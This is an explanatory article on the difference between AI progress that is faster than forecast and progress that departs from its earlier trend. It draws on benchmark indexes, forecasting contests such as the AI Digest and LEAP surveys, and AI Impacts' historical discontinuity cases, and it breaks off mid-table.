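# Faster-than-forecast AI progress versus discontinuous AI progress

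## Two claims about the speed of AI progress

Researchers track progress in artificial intelligence (AI) mainly by comparing the scores of successive generations of models on the same tests. People who call that progress surprisingly fast may be making either of two claims. The first is that AI systems reached certain scores sooner than people had predicted. The second is that progress departed from its earlier trend, with new scores well above what that trend would have produced.

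Each claim compares a result with a different baseline. A *forecast miss* is the result minus what a named forecaster or group predicted for that date. A *trend departure* is the result minus the value obtained by extending the earlier data of the same series. Either can be large when the other is small. A forecaster who expected AI to stall will miss badly in a year when scores continue their earlier trend, while one who expected a breakthrough may not miss at all in a year when scores jump.

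### Benchmarks and saturation

A benchmark is a standard test for AI systems. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji et al., 2021) describes it as one or more datasets, together with a metric, that a community of researchers takes to represent some task or ability and uses to compare methods. In the simplest case, the dataset is a list of questions with known answers, and the metric is the percentage a model gets right.

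A percentage score cannot exceed 100, and faulty questions often make the real maximum lower. Once the best models score near that maximum, the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them and is said to be saturated. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are too close together to separate statistically and are near the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. The paper measures saturation by comparing the gap between the first and fifth models on each benchmark with the expected noise in the scores. Of 60 language-model benchmarks, 29 showed high or very high saturation. However, the measure mostly reflects how close the scores are to each other, so a benchmark on which every leading model is stuck at the same low score can also count as saturated.

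In *Interpreting ECI*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, estimates that benchmarks usually last one to three years. Such short series make it hard to tell whether progress has departed from its earlier trend, because they barely establish one. Scores also flatten near a benchmark's ceiling, even if the models keep improving.

### Composite indexes

One remedy is to combine many benchmarks into a single number, a composite index. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks, by Epoch AI's count. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners have long needed to compare students who sat different papers. As Epoch AI sets it out, each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is then

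score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

which traces an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score rises as capability passes that point. Epoch AI estimates all these numbers together from the scores alone, without using release dates or computing power. The benchmarks need to overlap for this to work: models that took both an old easy test and a new hard one tie the two to the same scale. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes them by placing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150.

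The formula also shows why a single benchmark is poor evidence of a leap. Epoch AI gives the ARC-AGI and WeirdML benchmarks the same difficulty, 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML has a slope of 0.08. If models improved by a steady 10 index points a year, from 130 to 160 over three years, the formula would give ARC-AGI scores of about 4%, 25%, 72% and 95%. Someone watching only ARC-AGI would see a gain of 47 percentage points in the middle year, more than double the previous year's gain, and might well conclude that there had been a breakthrough. On WeirdML, the same models would score about 23%, 39%, 59% and 76%, which looks like a steady climb.

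An index has its own weakness because it combines many abilities into one number. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), who introduced the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found that Claude models scored higher on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and lower on one that involved images. They also think their selection of benchmarks probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. An index can therefore start rising faster because AI companies improved quickly at the abilities it weights heavily.

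### The time horizon

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures progress in human working time. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. As *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert, in most cases by paying skilled people to do it. It then runs an AI agent on the tasks and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%. For example, an agent that nearly always completes ten-minute tasks and hardly ever completes day-long ones might have a time horizon of two hours.

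The two hours are the time a person would need for the task, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies between tasks of the same length. When METR looked at a GPT-5 agent on tasks close to its horizon, the agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they suit a newcomer to a project better than most real work does.

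One of the measure's main authors complained in a note for METR (2026) that many people overstate its precision. Saturation also affects the measure. It has no maximum score of 100%, but it is limited by the length of the longest task in the set, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the expanded set as nearly saturated.

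### Forecasts and trend lines

A forecast is a statement about what will happen. It may be a point estimate, such as "the best score in December will be 60%", or a spread of probabilities, such as a 10% chance of a score below 45%, a 50% chance of one below 60%, and a 10% chance of one above 80%. For a yes-or-no event, it is a single probability. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses an AI Digest survey that asked for both scores and probabilities and summarised the answers by the median, the middle one.

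Whether a result counts as a forecasting error depends on whether the forecast was a single number or a range. If the best score in December is 70%, it beats the point estimate by ten percentage points but falls well inside the range of the forecaster who gave probabilities. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will see one result in five fall outside an 80% range. A group's median also does not show how many of its members expected the high result.

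Extending a trend is more mechanical. Someone picks a series and a starting date, fits a line or curve to the results, and reads off its value at a later date. They can do this without believing the projection. Ho and colleagues call their own projection of this kind naive because it leaves out what drives the trend. Slower growth in computing power could bend the line down, and AI systems that speed up AI research could bend it up.

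Whether a result is above trend depends on the curve used to extend the trend. Suppose an index stood at 100, 105, 115 and 130 in four successive years. The best-fitting straight line gives 137.5 for the fifth. But the yearly gains were 5, 10 and 15, and a curve that continues that pattern gives 150. A result of 150 would then be 12.5 points above the straight line and exactly on the curve. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits eight candidate curves and checks how well each predicts later results that were left out of the fit. The scale matters too. A time horizon that doubles at regular intervals makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so staying on that trend means adding more and more hours each year.

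### The four combinations

Suppose an index has risen 10 points a year for several years and now stands at 130. If the trend continues in a straight line, it will reach 140 next year. A forecaster may predict a higher or lower number, and the actual result may also be above or below 140.

| Case | Forecast | Trend value | Result | Forecast miss | Trend departure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) As forecast, on trend | 140 | 140 | 140 | 0 | 0 |
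| (b) Above forecast, on trend | 134 | 140 | 140 | +6 | 0 |
| (c) As forecast, off trend | 155 | 140 | 155 | 0 | +15 |
| (d) Above forecast, off trend | 145 | 140 | 155 | +10 | +15 |

In case (b), the forecaster may have thought that AI companies were running out of good training data. Either they weren't or it didn't matter. The forecaster's mistake needs an explanation, even though the index rose by 10 points, as it does every year.

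Case (c) is the reverse. The index gained 25 points in a year instead of 10, but the forecast had predicted this, perhaps because the forecaster knew about a new training method and judged its effect correctly. The extra 15 points equal a year and a half of progress at the old rate, and researchers measure discontinuities in such years of progress.

In case (d) the forecaster expected some acceleration, but less than occurred. The forecast miss and the departure from trend are both positive here but differ in size, and they can also have opposite signs. A forecaster who had predicted 170 would have been 15 points too high in the same year that the index jumped 15 points above its trend.

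The forecast miss equals the trend departure plus the amount by which the forecast was below the trend line. In case (d), the departure was 15 points and the forecast was 5 points above the line, so the miss was 15 − 5 = 10 points. A reader who knows that AI beat a forecast by 10 points can't work out the departure without also knowing how far the forecast was above or below the line.

### Two meanings of "expected"

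A news report could describe AI progress in both case (b) and case (c) as "faster than expected". Progress was faster than a person expected in case (b), but in case (c) it was only faster than the line, and the one person who made a forecast expected exactly what happened.

The specialist literature uses the word in the second way but does not always mark the difference. Matthew Barnett's *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (2020) quotes the researcher Katja Grace, who defines a technological discontinuity as an advance that pushes a measure of progress "substantially above what would be expected based on extrapolating past progress". This definition is clear enough because it states where the expectation comes from. Without the words "based on extrapolating past progress", it would be a statement about surprise. A textbook by CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, contrasts capabilities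 that improve "smoothly and predictably" with those that arrive in "sudden, unexpected jumps". "Smoothly" and "sudden" describe a curve, and "predictably" and "unexpected" may do so too if the prediction is an extrapolation, but most readers will think the second pair is about whether people were surprised.

The confusion is harmless when forecasters extend the trend, because the forecast and the trend value are then the same. But some forecasters use other methods. Epoch AI read the reasons that respondents to the AI Digest survey gave for their answers on one cybersecurity benchmark, and found that some had relied on how hard the test seemed instead of extrapolating from its past scores.

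### Timelines and takeoff

Both claims come up in arguments about where AI is heading, in which timelines and takeoff are easy to confuse. *Timelines* are views on when AI of a given power will exist. *Takeoff* is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, or the economic change that goes with it. Barnett's list has about a dozen definitions of takeoff, some based on calendar time and others on economic growth.

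People can agree on timelines and still disagree about takeoff. In the newsletter *Planned Obsolescence*, Ajeya Cotra imagines that in 2028 AI becomes able to do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries and robotics. She asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would then make in each calendar year. Even given the 2028 date, some people expect centuries' worth of technology soon afterwards, once AI has spent some months improving itself. Others expect a transformation over several years, and still others think research would go only modestly faster.

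The speed of a takeoff is distinct from its continuity. In a *continuous takeoff*, each more powerful system follows slightly weaker ones with slightly smaller effects, but the whole sequence may still be quick. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is very steep even though every point is close in height to the points a millimetre away. Similarly, an index that rises 30 points every year is rising fast but staying on trend.

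Much of the takeoff debate is about whether people will get warning from weaker systems, and time to react, before stronger ones arrive. Departures from the trend are more direct evidence on this than missed forecasts. Progress that is faster than forecast may be a good reason to shorten one's timelines, but it does not by itself show whether capabilities are arriving gradually or in jumps.

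## How AI progress has compared with forecasts

To state a forecast miss exactly, one has to know who made the forecast, when, for what date, and how to measure the gap between forecast and result. The simplest measure is the difference in score, in points. Another is the time between the date a score was reached and the date the forecaster predicted for it. If forecasters gave probabilities, one can also look at how likely they thought the actual result was.

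These measures can give different results. Near a benchmark's ceiling, a result that arrives three years early may be only a few points above the forecast. The date of the forecast also matters because if a model comes out halfway through a survey, early and late respondents have different information. This happened in 2022 and again at the end of 2024.

### The 2021 contest

In August 2021 the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts through Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. Participants predicted the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Two of the benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, tested language models. MATH consists of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions ranging from school to professional level.

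The best MATH score at the time was 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, but the actual score was 50.3%. On MMLU, they expected 57.1% and the actual score was 67.5%. Both scores were above the forecasters' 90% confidence ranges. Their forecasts for the other two benchmarks were much more accurate. The video-recognition score was 75.3%, against a forecast of 73.0%. On a test of how well image classifiers withstand deliberately misleading pictures, the score was 66.6%, against a forecast of 70.4%.

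Forecasters predicted a top score of 12.7% on MATH, but the result was 50.3%, a miss of 37.6 points. Progress was about three years ahead of their forecasts, since they had expected 52% in June 2025. The size of the miss depended on when the question closed, because the developers of a model called Minerva published its 50.3% score that same day. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) gives the previous record as 7%, so the forecast would have been almost six points too high if the question had closed a day earlier. The forecasters would still have been badly wrong about what was possible that summer, because they had given almost no chance to a score near 50%.

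The contest's design may partly explain the forecasting errors. The prize money averaged about $20 per question for each participant, and Hypermind's website limited how wide a range of outcomes a forecaster could enter. But Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good track record, whose forecast was not subject to the range limit. Samotsvety gave only about a one-in-four chance that the best MATH score would be above 50.3% in 2026.

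The second year was more mixed. By June 2023 the best MATH score was 69.6%, which was inside the range of Hypermind's new forecast, but the MMLU result was again far outside. Steinhardt had also made a personal forecast, which was more accurate. The MATH result fell at its 41st percentile, slightly below the middle estimate, and the MMLU result at its 66th. The crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting site, did about as well as Steinhardt, so anyone following its forecasts had little reason to call that year's progress surprising.

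### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear weapons or biological threats, and others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four AI results.

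| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Events that well-calibrated forecasters rate at 10% should happen about one time in ten, but all four of these events happened. This is weaker evidence of poor calibration than four independent misses would be, because general advances in language models lay behind all four results and the forecasters may have made one large mistake. The experts' 43.5% for QuALITY was hardly a mistake. The forecasts for the Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school pupils, are harder to excuse. Superforecasters had put the odds against that result at about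 42 to 1, and experts at about 11 to 1.

In the first stage of the tournament, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would exceed 55%. Steinhardt attributes this to their not having foreseen Minerva, which raised the record to 50% at about the time they were answering. They later raised their forecasts. The experts may have looked better at first only because they had heard about Minerva's result.

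Both groups overestimated progress in some other technologies, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also overestimated, by a factor of at least 30, how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air. Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individual participants were no more accurate than a simple formula that extended the current trend. However, many of the questions were about things that change slowly, which are easier to predict by extending a trend.

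Crowds also don't have a long history of underestimating AI. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) mentions a July 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions on Metaculus that found weak and inconclusive evidence of the opposite bias, towards expecting faster progress than occurred.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and o3 sharply raised the record on two of the five benchmarks. The table uses Epoch AI's figures, and the scores in brackets include o3. On RE-Bench, a score of 0 matches the performance of the code supplied with each problem, and 1 matches that of human experts.

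| Benchmark | Best score at the time | Median forecast | Result | Miss (result minus forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 (0.61) | 1.1 | 1.13 | +0.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software issues) | 55.0% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 points |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | +20 points |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | +12.6 points |
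| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2.0% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% | +0.7 points |

Two of the medians were almost exactly right, one was too high, and two were too low. Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast fairly close based on a result of 66.3%, but that result was later corrected to 72.6%, which doubled the forecast's error. The forecasters' stated uncertainty was about right. Depending on the benchmark, between 70% and 87% of their 80% ranges contained the true value.

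The FrontierMath forecast was accurate partly by luck. The median forecast was around 30% below the eventual result before o3 came out and around 10% above it afterwards, and these errors roughly cancelled in the combined figure. The scores also came from different testers. OpenAI measured the 24% score for o3 itself, while Epoch AI, whose tests decided the final result, never measured more than about 18.7% for the same model. On Epoch AI's measurements alone, the best score rose by 22 points during the year, compared with the 17 points implied by the table.

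The final RE-Bench score may also understate AI progress. It came from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven problems, and Epoch AI thinks Anthropic's or OpenAI's latest models, which were untested, might have scored higher.

The largest miss was on revenue. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion, so the forecast was too low by almost half. Only 58% of the 80% ranges contained the result. One reason was that the survey gave current revenue as $4.7 billion, using a figure for OpenAI from August 2024, but by the end of that year the true total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow 3.4 times. Applied to the later figure, that gives $21.8 billion, so the old figure explains about 40% of the miss. The rest came from underestimating growth, which was about 4.8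 times in the year.

The reference score for SWE-bench Verified was also out of date, because AI Digest didn't update the 55% figure until some weeks after the survey opened. The old score should have lowered the forecasts, but they were still too high.

### AI 2027 and its authors' marks

Some forecasters expected much faster progress than the survey's median respondent. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over the work of AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. The group's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, published in early 2026, estimated that overall progress on the quantitative predictions for 2025 was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Most of the qualitative predictions were on pace.

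The slowest measure was SWE-bench Verified, which also appeared in the AI Digest survey. The scenario predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast, at about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months after a company in the scenario did.

The 65% figure depends a good deal on the averaging method. The group averaged over categories of prediction because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power and it did not want them to dominate. A simple average of the individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. It can also be unclear which forecast to compare progress against. Progress on METR's time horizon, measured at an 80% success rate, was 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the group's April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times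 the pace of the curve the group had published, which contained an error.

*AI 2027* described what its authors thought was the single most likely course of events, but their median dates were later, as Benjamin Todd (2026) points out in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Progress could therefore fall behind the scenario without falling behind what they expected on balance. Still, the group's timelines lengthened during 2025.

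Timelines began to shorten again in 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that AI agents had improved at coding faster than the group expected over the previous three to five months. In August, the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put progress at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's speed. This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 65%, because it excludes the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the very slow SWE-bench result. The August update also found some clear failures in the scenario. China had apparently not merged its AI projects into a national effort, and the survey the group used to track public attention to AI showed no increase.

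In November, one measure of AI progress went from behind forecast to ahead of it. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and that AI itself was probably responsible for most of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this would put AI's contribution five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their own model had put the chance of such a speed-up below 4%. That is a large miss if METR is right, but METR's estimate is very uncertain. It would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

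### Forecasts for 2026

AI Digest repeated its survey for 2026. Entries closed on 25 January, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, and a full comparison must wait until the year ends. More is already known about the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has used since mid-2025 to survey AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public.

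In November and December 2025, the panel forecast the best AI score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% just after the survey closed. GPT-5.2 reached that score about five years earlier than the median expert expected.

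A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five. The forecast of 14% would have been about two, so GPT-5.2 exceeded it by about three problems. Earlier models had already solved three between them, though no single model had solved more than one. A few problems either way could therefore have changed the score a lot. But Todd reports that the record had reached 53% by the end of 2025, which is too far above the forecast to be explained by the small number of problems.

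In April and May 2026, the panel was surveyed again about AI capabilities and asked to forecast METR's 80% time horizon at the end of the year. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5, and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the model had nearly matched the experts' forecast with more than seven months left in the year.

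Todd, a panel member, made one of the clearest misses, predicting in August 2025 that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score was already 94% by September 2026. Most of the panel had expected lower scores than Todd had. Revenue also beat the forecasts again. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion by the end of 2026, but they passed $100 billion in July.

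AI has also improved at forecasting faster than expected. ForecastBench compares the accuracy of AI forecasts with that of superforecasters. Early in 2026, the median superforecaster on the panel expected AI to win by 2028, the median expert by 2030, and the median member of the public by 2033. By the middle of the year, the best systems had probably drawn level, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. They had not yet won, and some superforecasters had doubted that a win would mean much. Their objections, listed in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), include that the human baseline dates from a single round in 2024 and that, with new AI entries every two weeks, one of them might beat it by chance.

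The largest gap in years between forecast and outcome was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 published AI researchers answered a survey that included a question about when AI would solve an open mathematical problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of the prize problems in September 2026, about 28 years earlier. Todd had been far more optimistic than the researchers, but had given this only a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

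Some forecasters who had been accurate in 2025, or had even overestimated progress, also began to underestimate it. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey, predicted on 14 January 2026 that the 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40. A month later METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at around 12 hours, and Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that she now expected more than 100. The estimate was still only half her original forecast, but she expected that forecast to prove too low. METR's margin of error for the model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which covered almost every outcome she had thought likely.

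The blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, shows a similar change of direction. In 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* pushed back its forecast for AGI because the year had not brought the unusually fast progress that the writer had thought quite possible. The next year, *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* described several models in a row as better than expected.

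### Who forecasts, and about what

None of these groups is a random sample. AI Digest recruited its respondents mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. Nearly three-quarters said they had professional or academic experience in AI, and half expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. Their benchmark forecasts were about right on the whole, but they are weak evidence of how a typical economist or member of the public would have done. Within the survey, however, people who expected such machines by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected them later.

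Expert forecasts are also affected by self-selection. In 2022 Steinhardt had the impression, from hallway conversations, that AI researchers were underestimating progress even more than professional forecasters were. A year later he found the opposite among experts who had entered numerical forecasts with some money at stake. Experts who choose to enter such forecasts may be better informed than those who don't. But the best-informed may stay out. One person who took part in both Hypermind's contest and the 2022 tournament skipped the MMLU questions after learning GPT-4's score months before it was public.

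Public predictions have the opposite bias. *2025 in AI predictions* checked a collection of published predictions about 2025 and found that most had overestimated AI progress, likely because people who expect an uneventful year have little reason to announce it. Todd makes a milder complaint about the heads of AI companies, saying that what they predicted would happen in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

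The choice of questions also matters. Forecasters get asked about benchmarks that AI has not yet mastered, where forecasts can be too low by much more than they can be too high, because a record score cannot fall. When the MATH record was 6.9%, a forecast of 12.7% could be at most 5.8 points too high, but it could be 87 points too low. Large misses in points will therefore mostly be underestimates, even if forecasters' medians are too high as often as too low. AI companies also work hard on the best-known benchmarks, which are the most likely to attract forecasting questions.

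AI's effects on public opinion and the economy surprised forecasters less than benchmark scores and revenue did. AI Digest's respondents expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem in 2025, and about 0.6% did. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by late 2026, and there has been none.

Whether AI progress has been faster than forecast depends on whose forecasts are used, and FrontierMath scores are the clearest evidence of this. Around the start of 2025, AI Digest's respondents predicted a score of 40% by the end of that year, which was almost exactly right. More than six months later, with more information, most of the LEAP panel predicted less than 32% for the end of 2026. Scores therefore rose about as fast as AI Digest's respondents expected, but more than a year ahead of most of the LEAP panel's forecasts.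 Forecasts from 2021 and 2022 were mostly far too low on language-model benchmarks, whereas for 2025 the best-informed groups were roughly right, and some expected too much. In 2026, results have exceeded most of the forecasts that can already be checked, including some by people who were too optimistic about 2025.

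## What counts as a discontinuity

Applying Katja Grace's definition of a discontinuity requires deciding how to draw the trend and how far above it counts as "substantially" above. Grace and several colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, made these decisions when they searched the history of technology for abrupt advances. They hoped to learn how common such advances are, and so how likely one is in AI.

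### Measuring a jump in years

In AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the size of a discontinuity is the number of years by which the progress came early:

size in years = (new value − last value) ÷ earlier yearly rate − years elapsed

Suppose a metric had been rising by two units a year and stood at 600 five years ago, and an invention now takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate. It took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. Measuring the departure from the old trend gives the same figure, because the trend would have reached 610 by now and the extra 190 units equal 95 years of progress at the old rate.

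For exponential growth, ratios replace differences. If a quantity has been doubling every three years and then grows eightfold in one year, those three doublings amount to nine years of progress, so the discontinuity is eight years.

The formula measures how early progress comes, which isn't quite the same as how sudden it is. If a metric stands still for a century and then makes up the century's expected progress in a day, the size of the discontinuity is zero. The formula also fails when there was no earlier progress, because it divides by zero. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives the example of the number of Xootr scooters in the world, which went from zero to one on the first day of production. AI Impacts sets such cases aside, since every metric that starts at zero makes a similar jump. A new benchmark on which every model scores zero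 has the same problem.

Whether a jump counts as a discontinuity depends heavily on the earlier rate of progress, and choosing that rate takes judgement. AI Impacts requires at least two earlier data points. It treats a trend as linear or exponential unless the trend is very clearly something else, and leans towards exponential in doubtful cases. It reconsiders the trend at each new point. One unusually fast point doesn't change the expected rate, but after two in a row AI Impacts generally starts a new, steeper trend.

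AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) reports only discontinuities of at least ten years. It calls those below 100 years moderate and the rest large. Even a gap of this size may mean little if the earlier data are sparse or erratic, because the best-guess trend is then unreliable. So a researcher also judged whether each new point was clearly outside any plausible continuation of the old trend, and AI Impacts called those that were "robust". Of the 88 discontinuities listed, only 20 were robust.

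### Level jumps, slope changes and smooth acceleration

A metric can rise above its old trend in different ways. Let y be the metric, t the time, a + bt the old straight-line trend, and T the date of a break. J and c are positive numbers.

| Shape | Formula |
|---|---|
| Level jump | y = a + bt + J, from T onwards |
| Slope change | y = a + bt + c(t − T), from T onwards |
| Smooth acceleration | y = a + bt + ct², throughout |

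After a level jump, growth returns to the old rate and the metric stays J units ahead of the old line, whereas after a slope change the lead keeps growing. Smooth acceleration has no date T, because the rate was already rising before anyone noticed.

These shapes are hard to tell apart in data, even though their formulas are easy to distinguish. The three invented indexes below all equal 100 in year 0 and 130 in year 3.

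| Year | Level jump | Slope change | Smooth acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 107 |
| 2 | 120 | 120 | 117 |
| 3 | 130 | 130 | 130 |
| 4 | 155 | 150 | 146 |
| 5 | 165 | 170 | 165 |
| 6 | 175 | 190 | 187 |
| 7 | 185 | 210 | 212 |

In year 4, all three indexes are above 140, the value expected from the earlier average of 10 points a year. AI Impacts' formula gives discontinuities of 1.5, 1.0 and 0.6 years, so someone who sees only that year's result will find a modest jump in every case. By year 6, the index with the level jump is the lowest of the three. But the slope change and the smooth acceleration are still only two points apart in year 7, a difference that ordinary measurement error could easily hide.

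AI Impacts applies the distinction to the idea that AI might speed up AI research, which would speed up AI progress further. Strictly, this feedback loop isn't a discontinuity, because each step is only a little faster than the one before. But if the rate rose quickly enough, people living through it might not notice how it differed from a discontinuity.

### The historical cases

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of a jump. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* measures an explosive by how many kilograms of TNT would match one kilogram of it. Early explosives scored between about 1 and 3. The first nuclear weapon in the data, Fat Man, was about 7,000 years ahead of the exponential trend. It is still more than 3,000 years ahead if the trend is a straight line, or an exponential that leaves out early gunpowder.

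However, whether a development counts as a discontinuity depends heavily on the metric. AI Impacts estimates that an early plutonium bomb cost about $16,800 in 2014 dollars per ton of TNT equivalent to produce, or $111,000 with development costs spread over the first nine bombs. TNT cost roughly $10,500 a ton in 1920. The comparison is rough, because the TNT price covers only the explosive and the nuclear price covers the whole bomb, but it shows no sign of a jump in explosive power per dollar.

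The temperature record for superconductors jumped and then began rising faster. Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, but only below a certain temperature, and researchers had been slowly finding materials that work at higher temperatures. In 1987 a compound of yttrium, barium, copper and oxygen put the record 140 years ahead of the trend. The record had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year, and afterwards it rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, about 14 times as fast. Measured against the old rate, each ordinary year after 1987 would count as another 13-year discontinuity, so AI Impacts starts a new trend.

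A slope change can also occur without a large jump. Around the time of the first jet-propelled car, the land speed record's annual gain rose from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour. AI Impacts found no discontinuity of ten years or more when it fitted a single straight line to all the records, but it found four, of between 12 and 25 years, when it split the records into several lines.

The size of Royal Navy ships is the best historical example of how the choice of curve can create or remove a jump. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* covers the navy's largest battleships from 1637 to 1876. Treated as a straight line followed by an exponential, their tonnage, an old measure of cargo capacity, had 11 discontinuities of at least ten years. The largest was HMS Warrior in 1860, at 77 years. But a hyperbola also fits the data well:

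tonnage = (1 ÷ (c × year + d))^(1/3)

where c and d are constants. On this curve, growth speeds up continually, and no ship is even ten years early.

The hyperbola reaches infinity in about 1869. It reaches every finite ship size before then, so no ship can be early by more than the number of years remaining. HMS Warrior is nine years early on this curve largely because nine years were left. The SS Great Eastern, a giant passenger ship launched in 1858, goes from 416 years early on the exponential to 11 on the hyperbola for the same reason. Ship size did not become infinite in 1869, so a curve that fits the past without any jumps can still be a terrible forecast.

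The ships' designs help somewhat in choosing between the curves. AI Impacts found no dramatically new technology in three of the earlier record-breakers, Ville de Paris, Hibernia and Queen, although they were 25 to 41 years early on the standard fit. That makes smooth acceleration more believable for those years. A real jump is plausible for HMS Warrior, because it was one of the first two iron-hulled, armour-plated warships and wooden ships were near their structural limits.

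AI Impacts also examined two AI trends, in image recognition and chess, and found no ten-year discontinuity in either. AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012, is often credited with starting the modern boom in AI. It was less than ten years ahead of the trend whether AI Impacts used the error rate, its logarithm or its inverse. But AI Impacts extrapolated that trend from only two years of contest results. The chess data are much better, covering the best program's rating from 1984 to 2018. The largest jump, in 2007, was a bit over five years ahead of the trend.

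### How common jumps are

AI Impacts studied 38 trends. The table shows how many discontinuities it found and how many trends had at least one.

| | At least 10 years | At least 100 years |
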